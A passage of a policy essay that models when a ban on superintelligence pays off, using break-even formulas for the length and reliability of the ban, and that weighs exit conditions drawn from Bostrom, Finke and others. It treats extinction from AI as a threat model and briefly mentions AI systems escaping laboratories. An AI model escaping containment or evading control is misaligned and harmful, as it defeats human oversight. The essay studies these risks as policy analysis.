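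In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he is one of the people whose interests the model is supposed to represent. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy". Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a better view. He left the analysis of future generations' interests to later work, which he said might never get done.

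### How long waiting is worthwhile

A simpler model, with invented risks, shows how much depends on whose lives count. Let *p*₀ be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if somebody builds it now, and *p*₁ the chance if somebody builds it after *T* years of safety work. Let *k* be the fraction of what is at stake that each year of waiting loses. Waiting is better than building now if

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *k*)^*T* > 1 − *p*₀

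Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *k*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*T* < ln[(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁)] / ln(1 − *k*)

For people now alive, *k* is roughly their yearly death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is around 0.7 percent of the world's population. Waiting is worthwhile for up to about 24 years if it reduces the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, but only up to about a year and a half if it reduces the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent.

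| What each year of waiting loses | *k* | Longest worthwhile wait, 20% to 5% | Longest worthwhile wait, 5% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, at today's death rate | 0.7% | 24 years | 1.5 years |
| Lives, at the death rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 7 years | 5 months |
| A chance of losing humanity's whole future to something else (invented figure) | 0.1% | 172 years | 10 years |

Bostrom's death rate is higher because he spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years people have left. Today's rate is lower because much of the world's population is young, but it will rise among those now alive as they age. The true limit for people now alive is probably between the first two rows.

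The last row counts all future people. An individual death is just as bad for the person who dies, but it does not end the future, so *k* includes only other catastrophes that would end it. Two people who agree completely about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about whether a fifty-year ban is worthwhile.

These are break-even points, not recommended lengths. If researchers reduced the risk to 5 percent in ten years and could not reduce it further, ending the ban then would be better than waiting another fourteen years. With a risk of 5 percent and a *k* of 0.7 percent, another year of the ban is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least two-thirds of a percentage point. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses the same kind of rule and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

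The model assumes that superintelligence either kills everyone or delivers its full benefits, and it leaves out any improvement in quality of life. It also treats everyone alike, although Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people. Its most serious limitation is that nobody knows *p*₀ or *p*₁. A ban that also stopped safety research might end with *p*₁ still as high as *p*₀.

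Narrower AI could make waiting for superintelligence less harmful. Bostrom imagines a treatment that, within five years, slows age-related decline by 90 percent. Living people would then lose about as much from a fifty-year wait as they would now lose from a ten-year wait, and it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for fifty years. Advocates of a ban therefore have good reason to exempt and fund medical AI.

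### How reliable the ban has to be

The ban may also fail. Let *h* be the probability that it holds until the safety work is finished. If it fails, suppose a careless developer builds superintelligence with a risk *q* of killing everyone. If waiting itself costs nothing, the ban is better than building now when

*h*(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*₀

Solving for *h* gives

*h* > (*q* − *p*₀) / (*q* − *p*₁)

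If the risk is 40 percent from the careless developer, 20 percent from building now and 5 percent from building later, the probability that the ban holds, *h*, has to exceed 0.20/0.35, or about 57 percent. If building now carries only a 5 percent risk and building later 4 percent, with the careless developer's risk unchanged, *h* has to exceed about 97 percent. People who think superintelligence is already fairly safe should therefore support a ban only if it is nearly unbreakable.

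Yudkowsky and Soares would put *q* and *p*₀ at almost the same very high value. The required reliability is then close to zero, and almost any ban that might hold is better than building now. The 20 percent figure is based on the assumption that, without a ban, a fairly careful developer would build superintelligence first. If racing companies would build it at a risk of 30 percent, a ban needs only a 29 percent chance of holding.

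The next table adds the loss to people now alive from waiting, at 0.7 percent a year. Any breach is assumed to come at the end, so they bear the full loss whether or not one occurs.

| Length of the ban | Probability of holding must exceed | Highest acceptable chance of a breach per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 65% | 8% |
| 10 years | 74% | 3% |
| 20 years | 92% | 0.4% |

For people now alive, a twenty-year ban makes sense only if it is about seven times less likely to fail in any given year than a ten-year ban. But better algorithms would probably make a breach more likely over time. On these figures, a ban of decades makes sense for them only if it also slows research on better algorithms, as the MIRI draft would. For future generations, a long ban can make sense even if it is much less reliable, because they lose so little by waiting.

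The model treats a breach as an immediate disaster, although inspectors might discover and stop a secret project. A violator might also benefit from safety research published during the ban, so *q* could fall over time.

### Writing an exit into the ban

The losses from a ban grow every year if only living people count. If all future people count, a long delay does little harm, but a permanent ban could lose most of what the future might have contained. Suppose a good future requires superintelligence, and waiting would reduce the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. A 16 percent chance that the ban never ends would cancel the gain, because the chance of a good future would be 0.84 × 0.95, or about 80 percent, the same as without waiting. Someone who thinks people can have an excellent future without superintelligence has much less reason to worry about a permanent ban.

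The Sanders–Casar bill has no provision for ending its ban, though some of its supporters may not mean the ban to last forever. The Los Angeles Times quoted Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, as saying that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when a ban should end. Finke examined several, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that named a condition for ending the whole treaty. They mostly say how a single member can leave. Under international law, even a permanent ban can be ended if all its members agree, but any one of them could refuse.

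A fixed date is the easiest condition to check, but it isn't tied to safety. Finke warns that developers could spend the final years preparing to race, and that lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew. The Washington Naval Treaty ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving, and the naval powers soon began building much larger battleships. AI capabilities could jump even faster after a ban ended, because chips and algorithms might keep improving while it was in force. Finke proposes raising the limit on training compute in steps, which would make the jump smaller.

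Scientific consensus is closer to what matters, but someone has to choose the scientists. Experts at AI companies have money at stake, and those who have predicted disaster for years may be reluctant to declare the problem solved. Finke considers asking a council to compare the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. That is the right question, but governments might weigh the dangers differently from the council and resent its power over them.

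Governments could instead ask for a demonstrated safety method. Finke suggests a list of precise technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, that scientists would have to solve first. One candidate is a way to extract the algorithm inside a neural network and prove that it meets safety requirements. A proof is much easier to check than a forecast, but it guarantees only what the requirements specify, which may leave out something important. Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of the list and ignore its purpose. Scher and colleagues would rely on broader evidence, including a record of safety researchers solving problems for years. They would also want controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

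Public consent is a separate condition from safety, since people might not want superintelligence even if it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence requires both public consent and scientific consensus. The data center bill in the U.S. Senate leaves the judgment to Congress, which is accountable to voters, but only American ones. No institution can speak for the whole world on this question, and the old and the young might vote differently.

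### Learning about safety without building the system

A safety condition for ending a ban is useless if nobody can meet it while the ban lasts. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then study that system and use it in their work. Under his approach, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before deploying the system.

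Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. They doubt that early AGIs could solve the safety problem quickly, and more capable ones might solve it but would also be more dangerous. They also see little reason to be confident that the first AGIs would be trustworthy or controllable enough to help.

Bostrom's plan works only if people can contain the system while they study it. This year's escapes are a bad sign, and a pause before deployment gives no protection against a system that gets out of the laboratory. But the opposite plan could leave researchers studying weak systems for decades without learning what they need to know. Raising the compute limit gradually would be a compromise. Before each step, researchers could publish predictions of how the next systems would behave, and the limit would rise again only if the predictions came true. Correct predictions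 would be good evidence about the next small step, though Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the predictions might keep coming true until the step that kills everyone.

### Bans that last too long or end too soon

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists later worked out a way to set safe catch limits, but by then many members opposed whaling on principle, and the commission never put the method into use. The suspension is still in force and has become close to permanent for most countries, but Japan, which badly wanted to hunt, left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

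Bostrom describes how a ban on superintelligence could become permanent without anyone choosing that. He compares officials to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always intends to jump a minute from now. They could keep delaying the launch of superintelligence because the danger would be immediate and the benefits would come later. Officials who are neither very old nor very sick can always wait a little longer. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but an international body with wide discretion might put off the decision indefinitely.

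A ban could also end too soon if members can leave easily. Finke recommends four months' notice, rather than the twelve in the MIRI draft, because builders have completed a frontier data center in about four months. The shorter period would let members respond before an outsider caught up with them, but it would also help a member that wanted to break away and race. If leaving were too hard, some governments might cheat instead, or never join.

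Overall, Finke recommends a ban for a fixed period, with withdrawal allowed in extraordinary circumstances. A new organization, founded when the ban begins, would use that period to work out the conditions for resuming development. This is sensible because governments would not have to set the conditions when they know least about the problem. But they would be signing without knowing what would end the ban, and the organization might fail to agree on any conditions. The treaty would then need a rule for what happens when the period runs out. If the ban lapses by default, companies that want to resume development only have to block an agreement, and if it continues by default, people who never want superintelligence only have to do the same.
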